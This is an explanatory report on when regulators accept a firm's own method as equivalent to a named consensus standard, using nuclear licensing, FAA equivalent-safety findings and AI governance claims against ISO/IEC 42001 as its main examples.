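# Self-defined equivalents to a consensus standard: when regulators accept them and what proof they should require

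## Consensus standards and what it means to claim an equivalent

A consensus standard is a technical or management standard that a recognised body writes through an open, balanced process, with a vote and a procedure for handling objections. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, workplaces and buildings often name such standards in their rules instead of writing the technical detail themselves. Many also let a firm use another method if the result is as good. A self-defined equivalent is a method that the firm designs itself and claims is as good as the named standard. The question of equivalence now also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers' safety frameworks cite standards but rely on company procedures.

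Suppose one AI developer announces that an outside auditor has certified it to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and another announces that its own governance process is equivalent to that standard. The second claim sounds about as reassuring as the first but is harder to check. A regulator can check the first with a few emails asking who issued the certificate, which part of the company it covers and when it expires. To check the second, the regulator needs the firm's internal procedures, a clause-by-clause comparison with the standard (a gap analysis), and some reason to believe that the differences don't matter, and the firm may not have any of this in writing.

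The second developer could still be the safer of the two. A regulator therefore has to ask both whether the substitute can be as good as the standard and how the regulator would know. A firm's method may be excellent even if the firm has no evidence that would convince an outsider.

### How a consensus standard is made

Circular A-119, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016), sets out federal policy on standards. It lists five attributes of a consensus process: openness, balance, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus, which means "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". The detailed rules for most American standards come from a private accrediting body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025). Under these rules, an organisation that wants to write a standard first announces the project and then assembles a voting committee,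 whose members it sorts by interest, such as producers and users. The usual test of balance is that no single interest holds more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for other standards.

The draft then goes out for public comment. Anyone who objects must get a written answer with reasons. If the objection remains unresolved, the developer must present it to the whole committee so that members can change their votes. An objector who is still unhappy can appeal, but the rules guarantee only appeals about procedure.

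A minority of a committee can approve a consensus standard. Under an example rule that ANSI gives, a majority of the committee must cast a ballot, counting abstentions, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. On a committee of 30, if 16 members cast ballots and four of them abstain, eight of the remaining 12 votes are enough. After approval, the developer must revise or reaffirm the standard within five years unless it gets an extension, and ANSI withdraws any standard that goes ten years without either revision or reaffirmation.

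None of this proves that a standard is technically sound. According to the Laser Institute of America's *Z136 Consensus Process*, ANSI approves the process behind a standard, not its content, although its review board has a narrow power to refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest or unsuitable for national use. The procedural safeguards are also looser than they look. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) report in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies, sometimes dramatically, between organisations. ANSI requires a test for domination only if an interested party alleges it in writing. In one dispute over domination, the Academy Standards Board (2026), which writes forensic-science standards, was defending its document examination committee in June 2026 against a charge that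 one stakeholder group dominated it. By the board's own account, two appeal panels had already sided with the board.

The consensus process leaves a record of argument, because competitors, customers and inspectors have had a chance to object to each clause and someone had to answer them in writing. A firm that writes its own procedure need not go through any of this, and it can change the procedure at any time without telling anyone.

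### How a standard gains legal force

Most consensus standards start out voluntary, but commercial pressure can make them hard to avoid. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to consider compliance with certain AI standards when deciding whom to cover, and possibly to make it a minimum condition of cover. A developer that needed insurance would then have little choice but to comply.

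A regulator can give a standard more weight by stating in guidance that it will accept the standard as one way of meeting a rule. Firms may still do something else, but they must then show that their approach meets the rule. A presumption of conformity, as used in European Union product law, goes further by requiring authorities to treat a firm that follows the named standard as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, offered a weaker benefit. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that the Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework as grounds for an affirmative defence, which a firm has to raise and support itself.

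The strongest form is incorporation by reference, in which a regulator names a specific edition of a standard in a regulation, making its text binding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for decades with the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes. NRC representatives sit on ASME's committees and sometimes disagree with the outcome. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026), when the agency has a significant concern about a provision, it attaches a condition when it adopts the edition. Some conditions raise the level of safety, while others excuse plants from provisions that research or experience has shown to be needlessly strict. The same proposal would approve a batch of "code cases", which are ASME-published alternatives that plants may choose to use in place of parts of the Code. A separate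 NRC provision lets a plant propose its own alternative.

A standard's edition matters as much as its title. ASME publishes a new edition of this Code every two years, but in February 2026 the NRC was still proposing to adopt the 2023 edition. A firm that wants to use a newer edition than the binding one may therefore have to ask for permission to deviate. OMB asks agencies to review the standards in their regulations every three to five years and to explain any decision not to adopt the latest version.

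### The American preference for consensus standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1996) directs U.S. federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which limits their freedom to write their own. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), this turned the existing policy of OMB Circular A-119 into law. OMB has since revised the circular and still listed the January 2016 edition in May 2026.

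The Act allows an exception where using a consensus standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", and the head of the agency must then send OMB an explanation. The circular defines "impractical" broadly, to include standards that would fail to serve the agency's needs, are inadequate or inefficient, or are more burdensome or less useful than another standard. Agencies also keep their authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

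The policy's preference is for consensus standards over standards that the government writes for itself. It places no duty on private firms and doesn't forbid an agency to accept a firm's own method. OMB recommends that agencies consider allowing other standards as alternative ways of complying, where the agency's analysis finds them suitable. OMB lists many factors for judging suitability, including the level of protection a standard provides and the agency's ability to enforce it, but sets no threshold that an alternative must reach. Where no consensus standard will do, OMB points agencies towards other standards that are, among other things, widely used in the marketplace, so a procedure that only one company uses would have difficulty qualifying.

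### Equivalent in what respect?

The meaning of "as good" depends on the kind of standard. OMB's definition covers specifications for products, test methods, production processes and management practices, and a claim of equivalence needs different evidence for each.

With a product standard, the comparison can be fairly direct. If the standard calls for a certain steel in a pressure vessel and a firm prefers another alloy, engineers can test whether the substitute carries the same load at the same temperature for as long. The main difficulty is knowing which properties matter. A substitute test method has to give the same results as the original on the same samples, within a known error. If it reads consistently low, more bad items will pass a safety limit that regulators based on the original method, even if the laboratory works carefully.

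Process standards govern how people do work, such as welding a joint or reviewing software before release. The evidence that another process is equivalent lies in its output. A firm can compare defect rates over many runs, which takes time, or argue that each step in the standard exists to catch a particular fault and that its own steps catch the same faults.

Management-system standards are the hardest case. They describe how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk, audits itself and corrects mistakes, but set no level of safety for the product. Dhiman notes that one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, contains 38 controls under nine objectives but leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Two companies could both conform to it fully and release systems that differ greatly in safety. A firm that proved its process equivalent to ISO/IEC 42001 would have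 shown that it is organised as well as the standard requires. That has some value, but it is not evidence about a particular model.

How often firms need to claim an equivalent also depends on whether the standard is a performance standard or a prescriptive one. A performance standard states the required result and leaves the method open, while a prescriptive standard specifies the method, such as the material or how the item is built. A firm with an unusual method can meet a performance standard directly, so it needs to claim equivalence only when a standard prescribes something the firm doesn't do. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, though it recognises that many standards mix the two.

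### A ladder of claims

Firms describe their relationship to a standard in many ways, and the wording determines how much an outsider can check.

| Claim | Example of wording | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Standards such as X exist in this field" | Only that the standard exists |
| Informed by | "We drew on X in designing our process" | Whether the two look alike; there is no clause that the firm could fail |
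| Aligned with | "Our process aligns with X" | The firm's table of matching clauses, if it publishes one |
| Self-declared conformity | "We conform to X" | Each clause, but only with access to the firm's records |
| Commitment | "We follow the 2023 edition of X, except clause 8, where we do Y" | Each clause, each exception and its replacement, and any later change; proof of practice still needs records |
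| Certification | "Body B has certified us to the 2023 edition of X" | The certificate's scope and dates, and the standing of the certifier |

Claims of alignment usually rest on a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one document to those of another. Dhiman compared ISO/IEC 42001, the US AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act, and argues that crosswalks between them can mislead because they hide differences that no mapping removes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard, the US framework is voluntary guidance and the AI Act is binding law. They also govern different things and conceive of risk differently. A single company's crosswalk can mislead in the same way if it matches a clause on "risk assessment" to a paragraph that uses those words for a much weaker exercise.

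A self-declaration leaves the firm more exposed, since the statement could turn out to be false. Its value depends on whether anyone asks for it. In September 2022, as Mondaq reported, OMB required federal agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed a secure-development document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a government publication, not a consensus standard). That requirement has since ended. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a new OMB memorandum lets each agency decide whether to ask. An agency that stops asking gives up a statement it could have held the vendor to.

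Standards change, so unless a commitment gives the year of the edition, nobody can tell which clauses the firm has accepted. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, tells firms always to give the full reference, as in "ISO 9001:2015". The list of exceptions is just as useful, because it shows a regulator where to look.

Certification bodies outside both the firm and ISO issue the certificates, and a national accreditation body can check that they work properly. ISO recommends that certifiers of management systems operate under another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The International Accreditation Forum, whose role an organisation called Global ACI has since taken over, also stressed that certifiers have to follow international rules. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. A regulator may well want a detailed commitment as well as a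 certificate, because the commitment shows what the firm does differently and the certificate only shows that somebody checked. OMB states no general preference between a supplier's own declaration and third-party certification.

"Equivalent" has no fixed place on this ladder. A firm can put the word in a press release or back it with a full gap analysis and test results. One of the clearer definitions comes from the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which OMB quotes in the circular. An importing country must accept another country's different measures as equivalent if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's own level of protection. The exporter must also give reasonable access for inspection and testing on request. Whoever makes the claim therefore bears the burden of proof and has a stated level to reach. Product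 standards can often supply such a level, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not, so a developer claiming an equivalent to it would first have to tell the regulator what its process is supposed to do as well as the standard.

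## How nuclear licensing handles alternatives to a standard

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, have ruled on substitutes for named standards since 1971. The legal force of a standard determines what a plant owner has to prove and when. An owner needs permission before departing from a standard in the regulations. An applicant that departs from NRC guidance has to explain the difference in its application. For many smaller changes at a licensed plant, the owner itself judges whether it needs permission.

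### Standards that bind by edition

Most of the binding standards appear in one section of federal regulations, 10 CFR 50.55a. In July 2026 the government's online text of that section, eCFR's *Codes and standards*, listed dozens of editions and addenda of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, the oldest from 1963. Old editions stay on the list because working plants still contain parts built to them. The section also covers ASME's code for testing pumps and valves, its quality assurance standard (NQA-1), and standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for protection systems, which detect trouble and shut the reactor down.

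The edition of the standard that binds a protection system depends on the age of the plant. A system in a plant that got its construction permit before 1971 can stay consistent with the terms of the original licence. Plants with permits from 1971 to May 1999 can choose among three IEEE standards, dated 1968, 1971 and 1991. Anyone who applied from 13 May 1999 onwards must meet the 1991 standard, IEEE 603-1991.

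A company applying to build a reactor in July 2026 was therefore working to a 35-year-old standard. IEEE has a 2018 edition, and according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the NRC planned to publish a final rule adopting it on 30 October 2026. Until that rule takes effect, an applicant that prefers the 2018 edition has to request it as an alternative, even though IEEE wrote both editions.

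When the NRC incorporates a standard into its rules, the other standards which that document cites do not become binding too. IEEE 603-1991, for example, refers to other standards, but the NRC has not approved any of them for incorporation. The NRC also does not accept everything in the editions it names. It barred most of the Code's rules for the earthquake design of piping in the 1994 to 2005 addenda, then accepted later versions with conditions. A firm could therefore prove that its practice is equivalent to a clause that the NRC has rejected.

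### Two tests for an alternative

Under paragraph (z) of 50.55a, an owner or applicant may use an alternative to one of these requirements only after the director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation has authorised it. The owner or applicant must show either that the alternative would provide "an acceptable level of quality and safety" or that complying with the requirement would cause hardship or unusual difficulty "without a compensating increase" in quality and safety. Both tests date from 1971, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rule changes that the agency proposed in July 2026.

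The first test requires an alternative to be acceptable, not equal to the Code's method. Suppose the Code's inspection method finds 95 out of 100 dangerous cracks and an owner's quicker method finds 92. The quicker method isn't equivalent, but the NRC could still authorise it if the plant would be safe enough with 92, perhaps because the cracks grow slowly and the next inspection would catch most of the rest. This is reasonable if the standard requires more than a particular plant needs. But paragraph (z) gives no figure for "acceptable". NRC staff decide what it means from their own judgement and earlier decisions, so someone who has read only the rule can't tell whether a proposal would pass.

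Under the hardship test, the NRC can knowingly accept less safety than the standard would give. The owner can concede that compliance would make the plant somewhat safer but argue that the gain is too small to justify the hardship. In practice, NRC staff have still looked for reasonable assurance that the component will hold. The test matters most when a part is already installed and very hard to replace. French regulators faced this problem with the reactor vessel at Flamanville.

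A separate provision covers inspections that are impractical, for example because a nozzle blocks access to part of a weld. The owner can request relief after attempting the inspection, up to 12 months after the inspection interval ends. The request must be based on difficulties the owner met in trying to comply, so a mere preference for a different method doesn't qualify. The NRC may grant relief if this would not endanger life or property and is otherwise in the public interest, and it may impose other requirements in exchange.

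### A longer wait between weld inspections

Many owners of pressurised-water reactors have used the first test to inspect their reactor vessels less often. The vessel is the thick steel container that holds the core. ASME's rules call for an examination of its main welds about once every ten years, and the owners asked to do it every twenty. The examination takes time during an outage and exposes workers to radiation, and the owners argued that earlier examinations had found few significant flaws.

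They still had to show how the extra ten years would affect the risk. An industry group did most of the analysis once, on a few pilot plants. Its engineers started from the flaws a weld might plausibly contain and calculated how far they would grow without an inspection. They then estimated how often the vessel would crack through if cold water suddenly chilled it while it was hot and under pressure. Years of neutron radiation make the steel more brittle, so the estimate depends heavily on the vessel's age and weld chemistry. The engineers compared the added risk with an NRC guideline, under which a rise of less than one in 10 million per reactor-year in the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity counts as very small.

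Once the NRC had accepted the general analysis, an owner had to show only that the analysis covered its vessel. The owner compared the brittleness of the steel, the vessel's temperature swings and the flaws found in the last inspection with the values for a pilot plant. NRC staff checked these inputs and gave their reasons in a safety evaluation before authorising the longer interval.

The alternative was worse than the standard if judged only by the number of inspections, because half as many examinations can't catch more cracks. The NRC accepted it because the owners could quantify the loss and the NRC had a guideline to compare it with. The figure comes from a model because the event is too rare to count directly. Each authorisation also covers a limited time. NRC staff clarified in 2023 that an alternative can last longer than one inspection interval, but only if the technical case supports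 the longer period.

### Code cases

An owner doesn't have to justify its own alternative if ASME has already published a suitable one. The NRC reviews ASME's published alternatives, called code cases, and lists the ones it accepts in regulatory guides. Three of these guides, last revised in March 2024, cover construction, inspection, and operation and maintenance. A fourth, issued in July 2025, lists cases that plants can use without conditions. The NRC has also published a list of cases it does not approve, and an owner would need the NRC's approval under paragraph (z) to use one of those.

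The conditions can be very detailed. Code Case N-729-6 covers inspections for cracks around the nozzles in the head, or lid, of a pressurised-water reactor's vessel. ASME first offered it to plants as an alternative, but the NRC made it compulsory and rewrote parts of it. One change applies to heads with fewer than eight "effective degradation years" (a measure of age that accounts for temperature) and no detected cracks of the relevant type. The owner can extend the interval between visual inspections of the bare metal to every third refuelling outage or five years, whichever is shorter, if it has examined the wetted surface of all the welds concerned and does a simpler visual check in the outages between.

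Some of the NRC's conditions amount to refusals. Owners may not use a note in the same code case on "sister plants" without the agency's prior approval. In a related case on pipe welds made with nickel alloys, the NRC bars owners from using two paragraphs about how much of a weld they must examine, and requires them to examine essentially 100 per cent of the required volume. It also requires evidence after approval. An owner that finds a new flaw, or unexpected growth in an old one, in a weld that has had preventive treatment must tell the NRC promptly and explain the cause within 30 days of restarting the plant.

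Regulators can also turn an alternative that needed case-by-case approval into a general rule. One example is peening, which compresses the surface of the metal so that cracks are less likely to start. Under an industry report on the technique, a plant that wanted fewer inspections of peened welds had to make its own request to the NRC. The regulation now allows fewer inspections without a request if the peening meets the report's criteria for performance, qualification and examination. Owners know in advance what they have to show, and the NRC no longer has to decide the same question for each plant.

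### Departing from guidance

Most regulatory guides are not binding, unlike those on code cases, which the NRC has written into the regulation. Each describes one method that the staff will accept. An applicant can use another method if it provides a sufficient basis for the safety findings that a licence requires, and the staff can't refuse it just because it differs from the guide. Following the guide is usually quicker.

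The Standard Review Plan, a manual for the NRC staff who review applications, works in a similar way. It sets acceptance criteria for each part of a plant but does not bind applicants. However, 10 CFR 50.34(h), which the NRC adopted in 1982, required an applicant for a water-cooled plant to identify every difference between its proposal and those criteria, including differences in design, analysis and procedure. The applicant also had to explain how each alternative complied with the regulation behind the criterion.

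The rule makes the applicant do the gap analysis, and the alternative has to meet the regulation rather than match the method in the Plan. This is fairer to an unusual design, which might meet the regulation in a way that the Plan's writers never considered. The gap analysis also helps the reviewers, who can start with a list of differences from the Plan instead of searching the whole application for them.

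### Commitments in quality assurance

Quality assurance is the part of nuclear regulation closest to a management-system standard, because it governs how an organisation controls design, purchasing, manufacture and testing. The Atomic Energy Commission added Appendix B, a set of 18 quality assurance criteria, to its licensing rules in 1970. Each applicant must describe how its own programme satisfies them.

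The criteria are general, so owners commonly build their programmes on NQA-1, which turns the criteria into detailed requirements. The programme description names the edition the owner follows and lists the owner's exceptions to it. For example, an owner might commit to the 2015 edition except for one clause on supplier audits, and then describe the audits it will do instead. Once the NRC has accepted the description, inspectors can compare it with what the owner's staff do.

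A firm's own commitments can bind it on matters the standard doesn't cover. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a firm that builds components to the ASME Code must apply the commitments in its programme description even on subjects that neither the Code nor NQA-1 addresses.

Later changes fall under 10 CFR 50.54(a). An owner needs the NRC's approval before changing its programme only if the change reduces the commitments that the NRC accepted. For example, an owner that had promised to audit a supplier every three years would probably need approval to do so every five. Moving to a more recent quality standard that the NRC has approved does not count as a reduction. Neither does using an exception that the NRC has already approved at another plant, as long as the reasons for that approval also apply to the owner's plant.

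This depends on the original commitment being specific. If an owner had promised only to run a programme "aligned with" NQA-1, nobody could say whether five years between audits was a reduction. A specific commitment prevents the owner's practice from drifting unnoticed after the NRC accepts it, but the NRC still has to judge at the outset whether the owner's exceptions are harmless.

### Finland and the IAEA

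Finland's test is closer to true equivalence. Under section 7 r of the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the detailed safety requirements of the regulator, STUK, bind the licence holder, but the holder may propose another procedure or solution. STUK may approve it if the holder convincingly demonstrates that it achieves the required level of safety. The section has no separate hardship test, so a holder can't win approval by showing that compliance would be difficult and bring little benefit.

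The Finnish approach gives a plant less freedom to depart from a requirement than the NRC's does, at least on paper. In the crack inspection example, a Finnish owner would have to show that finding 92 cracks out of 100 still provides the level of safety the requirement was meant to ensure, possibly with some other measure added, whereas an American owner could argue that 92 was acceptable in itself. In practice the two arguments may be much the same, because both regulators have to decide what level of safety they are protecting before they can judge the substitute.

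The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for national regulators to draw on but does not license plants. Its safety guides recommend particular measures "or equivalent alternative measures". Countries can therefore use other methods, but each regulator must decide what counts as equivalent and who has to prove it.

### Part 53 and the July 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and several of the routes described here are now changing. The agency had already been working on Part 53, a new set of licensing rules whose final version it published in March 2026. The older rules were developed around water-cooled reactors, and the ASME Code requirements in 50.55a apply only to those. Part 53 can cover any type of reactor, and the NRC said in a press release that applicants using it would no longer need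 exemptions from requirements written for water-cooled designs.

Part 53 also changes how an applicant chooses its codes. The version that the NRC released for comment in 2024 required designers to use generally accepted consensus codes and standards that the agency had endorsed or otherwise found acceptable, but it did not set a fixed list of editions. That gives the designer of a gas-cooled reactor, for example, a wider choice, though the NRC still has to accept the code it picks. Under Part 53, an owner may also switch to a new method of safety analysis without prior approval if it can use that method under a consensus code or standard that the NRC has approved.

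The July 2026 proposal is much larger, with 17 provisions. The NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry a total of $1.86 billion before discounting. It would keep both tests in paragraph (z) but apply them to every requirement in 50.55a. Paragraph (z) does not currently cover definitions that the NRC added to the section in 2024, including one that determines how long a plant's inspection programme may stay on one edition of the Code. Owners that wanted a different definition have therefore had to seek formal exemptions, which the agency had not expected.

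A new section, 50.220, would go further by letting applicants propose their own acceptance criteria in place of prescriptive ones elsewhere in the licensing rules. Applicants could also depart from the general design criteria, the NRC's basic requirements for a reactor's design, if they justified the departure in the application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisory body, supported this approach in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It noted that applicants would still have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster). Under draft guidance, applicants should specify their criteria, including numerical values or performance targets, and consider the combined effect of all their substitutions.

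### Changes that an owner approves for itself

A nuclear plant could not operate if the NRC had to approve every new valve and revised procedure. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an owner may make a change without prior approval unless it crosses one of several thresholds. Two of these are a more than minimal increase in the frequency of accidents and a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. The owner decides whether a change crosses a threshold, so 50.59 comes closer than any other route to letting a firm certify its own substitute.

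The July proposal would let owners use numbers to show that an increase is minimal. Most plants already have a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core or release radioactivity. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the limits as follows, per reactor-year:

| Measure | Increase from one change must be below | Plant's total must be below |
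|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release frequency | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The limits on a single change are strict, but the total limits still allow many small changes to add up to a large increase in risk. If a plant had a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 and each change added 4 in 10 million, the owner could approve almost 200 changes before reaching the core damage ceiling. The plant's calculated risk would then be nearly five times its original level. The owner would also have to stay within the release limits and preserve safety margins and defence in depth, and so might have to stop much sooner.

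The committee found the draft guidance weak on those last two conditions. It saw plenty of detail on risk models and frequency limits, but little on how an owner should decide whether it has preserved margins and defence in depth. The draft calls for "documentation and justification" and otherwise leaves the decision to the owner's judgement. NRC staff currently review that judgement when an owner applies for a risk-informed licence amendment, but under the proposal the owner would approve its own. The committee recommended that the NRC focus its early audits on these self-approvals and adjust the guidance based on what it finds. The committee was less worried about the risk models, because outside experts have repeatedly reviewed those of existing plants over decades.

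The proposal would also loosen the rules on calculation methods. At present an owner needs a licence amendment to change part of a method described in its safety analysis, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or to switch to a different method that the NRC has not approved for that use. The agency wanted to stop owners from using up safety margin by choosing a more favourable calculation. In 1997, NRC staff said that calculating a plant's behaviour with one method before a change and another afterwards does not give a valid comparison, because part of the difference comes from the methods. The staff wanted owners to use the same valid method for both.

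This caution can keep cruder methods in use, because an owner with a better tool may stay with the old one to avoid an amendment. The NRC now proposes to approve an owner's programme for testing its models instead of reviewing every change to a model. The programme would have to check that the software solves its equations correctly, that its predictions match reality and that the owner knows how uncertain those predictions are. Each method would need its own process, because the NRC rejected a single generic process for every reactor and type of calculation.

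The NRC and its advisory committee disagree about who would benefit from the change. The agency expects it to be particularly helpful to advanced reactors, which have little data when they are first licensed and could update their methods as they gain experience. The committee thinks those reactors may find it difficult to use because they lack the operating record and test data needed to show that a model works. Established suppliers have both, and the committee thought the guidance seemed to be written mainly for existing plants. The committee's argument looks stronger for a reactor's first years, because even a good testing programme can show only how far a model agrees with the evidence that exists at the time.

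### Appendix T

The July proposal would also add Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to the quality assurance rules in Appendix B. Critics told the NRC that Appendix B was inflexible, dated, inconsistent with international standards and unfamiliar to many ordinary suppliers. Appendix T has 11 main criteria, allows lighter controls for parts that matter less to safety and adds requirements for software. It draws on ISO 19443, a consensus standard that adapts the general quality standard ISO 9001 to nuclear suppliers.

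An applicant could use Appendix T only if it met three conditions:

- The plant has to follow an earlier one of the same design that some company, not necessarily the applicant, has already built and operated at commercial scale in the United States or abroad. The application has to name that reference plant.
- Any departures from the reference plant must leave unchanged the classification, design, manufacture, construction and operation of the equipment in its licensing basis.
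- The application has to include the procedures that the applicant will use to carry out Appendix T.

Management-system standards do not cover the safety of the product, and these conditions make up for that. Since the applicant has to copy a working plant, the NRC would already have evidence about the equipment, the design and the manufacturing methods. The agency has found that detailed designs and quality procedures for a first-of-a-kind plant are often not ready when it reviews the application, so its inspectors check them at suppliers' sites during construction.

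Appendix T would require the applicant to choose an industry standard, either NQA-1 or another suitable one, and record the choice. The applicant would then have to identify any gaps between that standard and Appendix T's own requirements and address them in the quality management system it submits to the NRC for approval. Certification to an industry standard would therefore not be enough on its own. However, the applicant would not have to prove that its chosen standard is equivalent to NQA-1, because the NRC would measure both against the same criteria.

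Appendix T would be stricter than the existing rule in one respect. Under 50.54(a), an owner with an Appendix B programme can make changes without prior NRC approval if they don't reduce its commitments. The proposal would require prior approval for changes to an Appendix T system, and the NRC asked the public for views on this. A firm that often revises its procedures might replace one burden with another, because it would have to seek approval for the changes.

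The NRC originally intended to stop overseeing suppliers under Appendix T, but the Commission softened the wording. In the transcript of NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), staff member Deanna Zhang explained that the text now says oversight "may" end, so that inspectors could still visit a supplier if there were serious problems. When a committee member asked what would trigger a visit, she mentioned reports of defects, allegations, and problems abroad that might affect the American market. Inspectors would mostly respond to reported problems instead of looking for them. That may be enough for a supplier they have inspected before that is making the same part for the same design, but it depends on someone noticing and reporting the defect.

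The advisory committee judged that Appendix T would serve the same purpose as Appendix B for repeat plants, and suggested that the NRC consider allowing it for first-of-a-kind plants too. Staff had told the committee that their comparison of the two appendices showed that Appendix T covered every attribute of quality. Restricting it to later plants could also force a supplier to run two quality programmes for the same design. Both points are fair, but a clause-by-clause match would not replace the evidence that a reference plant provides. If the NRC allowed Appendix T for first plants, it would have a good reason to keep inspecting their suppliers.

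The committee also found gaps in the draft. Appendix T was inconsistent about whether it covers equipment that is important to safety but not formally labeled "safety-related". The software rule for digital controls was even narrower, because it required only assurance that safety functions would work under the conditions a plant's designers plan for. The rule might therefore not cover digital equipment that provides backup protection in other conditions. An applicant could follow the text exactly, close every gap it had found between its chosen standard and Appendix T, and still have weak controls on that equipment.

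### Whether the proposal has become final

In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on course to have the rules ready by the President's 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The July proposal has fallen behind that schedule. Public comments closed on 31 August, and the next day the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

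The NRC has meanwhile finished other parts of the programme. On 22 October 2026 it issued a final rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from Energy Department and Defense Department reactor projects. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency called this the first major change to its reactor regulations under the President's order, so the July proposal was not yet final. On 3 November the agency published new procedures for contested licensing hearings, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) described as the most significant changes to the NRC's rules of practice since 2004. Until a final version of the July proposal takes effect, owners have to work with paragraph (z), 50.59 and Appendix B as they stand.

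The advisory committee supported the July package in general terms but warned that provisions could contradict each other because the package was broad and the work was done quickly. It asked staff to check for contradictions before finalising the rule. The committee's role may shrink, because the September tracker also listed a planned rule to rescind some or all of its functions.

The NRC may also have fewer experienced people to judge the alternatives it receives. FedScoop reported that the agency has lost staff at an unusual rate and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were the most senior and experienced. Reviewers applying a test as open as "an acceptable level of quality and safety" need to know what earlier applicants had to show and be able to tell when a new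 one has shown less.

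## Equivalence tests in aviation, workplaces, buildings and data security

The NRC's main test for an alternative is whether the result is acceptable. Regulators in other fields more often want a comparison with the safety the rule would have provided, a design that follows the code, or the purpose of a single clause. They also differ on who must prove the case and when. An American aircraft maker must convince the government before its design is approved, but an American hospital can decide for itself that a listed security measure doesn't suit it, record why, and proceed.

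### Aircraft with an equivalent level of safety

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a new aircraft design, it must find that the design meets the airworthiness rules or that any unmet provisions are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety" (14 CFR 21.21, eCFR). The applicant supplies the drawings, test reports and calculations, and signs a statement that it has complied. That signature isn't enough to establish equivalence, because the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the applicant to certify that compensating factors exist "as agreed upon by the Administrator" of the FAA.

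The word "compensated" means that a design can be weaker than the rule in one respect if it is stronger in another. The Cirrus SR20, a small single-engine aeroplane that the FAA certified in 1998, is a well-known example. The rules of the time called for flight tests to show that such an aircraft could recover from a spin. Cirrus instead offered a wing that made a spin less likely and a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Many fatal spins begin too close to the ground for any pilot to recover, so there was a good argument that preventing spins would save more lives, and the FAA accepted it. But this kind of trade is hard to verify, because it requires comparing the accidents that the new features would prevent with those that the missing feature would have prevented, and flight tests can't measure either number.

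*Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an FAA order for its own staff, sets out the agency's procedure. Staff record the negotiation with an applicant in an "issue paper", which gives the background, each side's position and the conclusion. The FAA states its position first on most questions, but an applicant who asks for a finding of equivalent safety must go first and supply all the data the FAA needs. A separate standards office then compares the paper with similar ones from other projects and must approve the finding before the FAA approves the design. The agency adopted issue papers because staff used to handle such questions verbally and by letter, and many unresolved problems came to light only late in a project.

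The FAA also writes a memorandum for the public. It names the rules involved, describes the features that do not comply and those that compensate for them, and explains why the result is as safe as the rule intended. It records which parts of the finding the owner must preserve throughout the aircraft's life. Staff must leave out proprietary information, so a competitor can follow the reasoning but may not see the data behind it. If the same issue paper recurs across projects, the FAA takes this as a sign that it should write general guidance, much as the NRC turned case-by-case approvals of peening into a rule.

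When a novel design feature falls outside the airworthiness rules, the applicant has no rule to claim equivalence to, so the FAA writes "special conditions" for that design. These contain the standards it thinks necessary to reach the level of safety in the existing rules. The FAA publishes a proposal in the Federal Register before issuing them, and the applicant has to show that the feature complies.

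The FAA also uses other thresholds for other products. These rules, again from the eCFR, cover two of them:

- **Surplus military aircraft.** The FAA can excuse an applicant from strict compliance if its method gives "substantially the same level of airworthiness" and strict compliance would be a severe burden. The applicant needs both, whereas a nuclear plant owner can rely on hardship alone if compliance would bring too little extra safety.
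- **Simple personal aircraft.** For the "primary" category, which has no more than four seats and an unpressurised cabin, the FAA can choose criteria that give a level of safety it finds acceptable. This is close to the NRC's main test.

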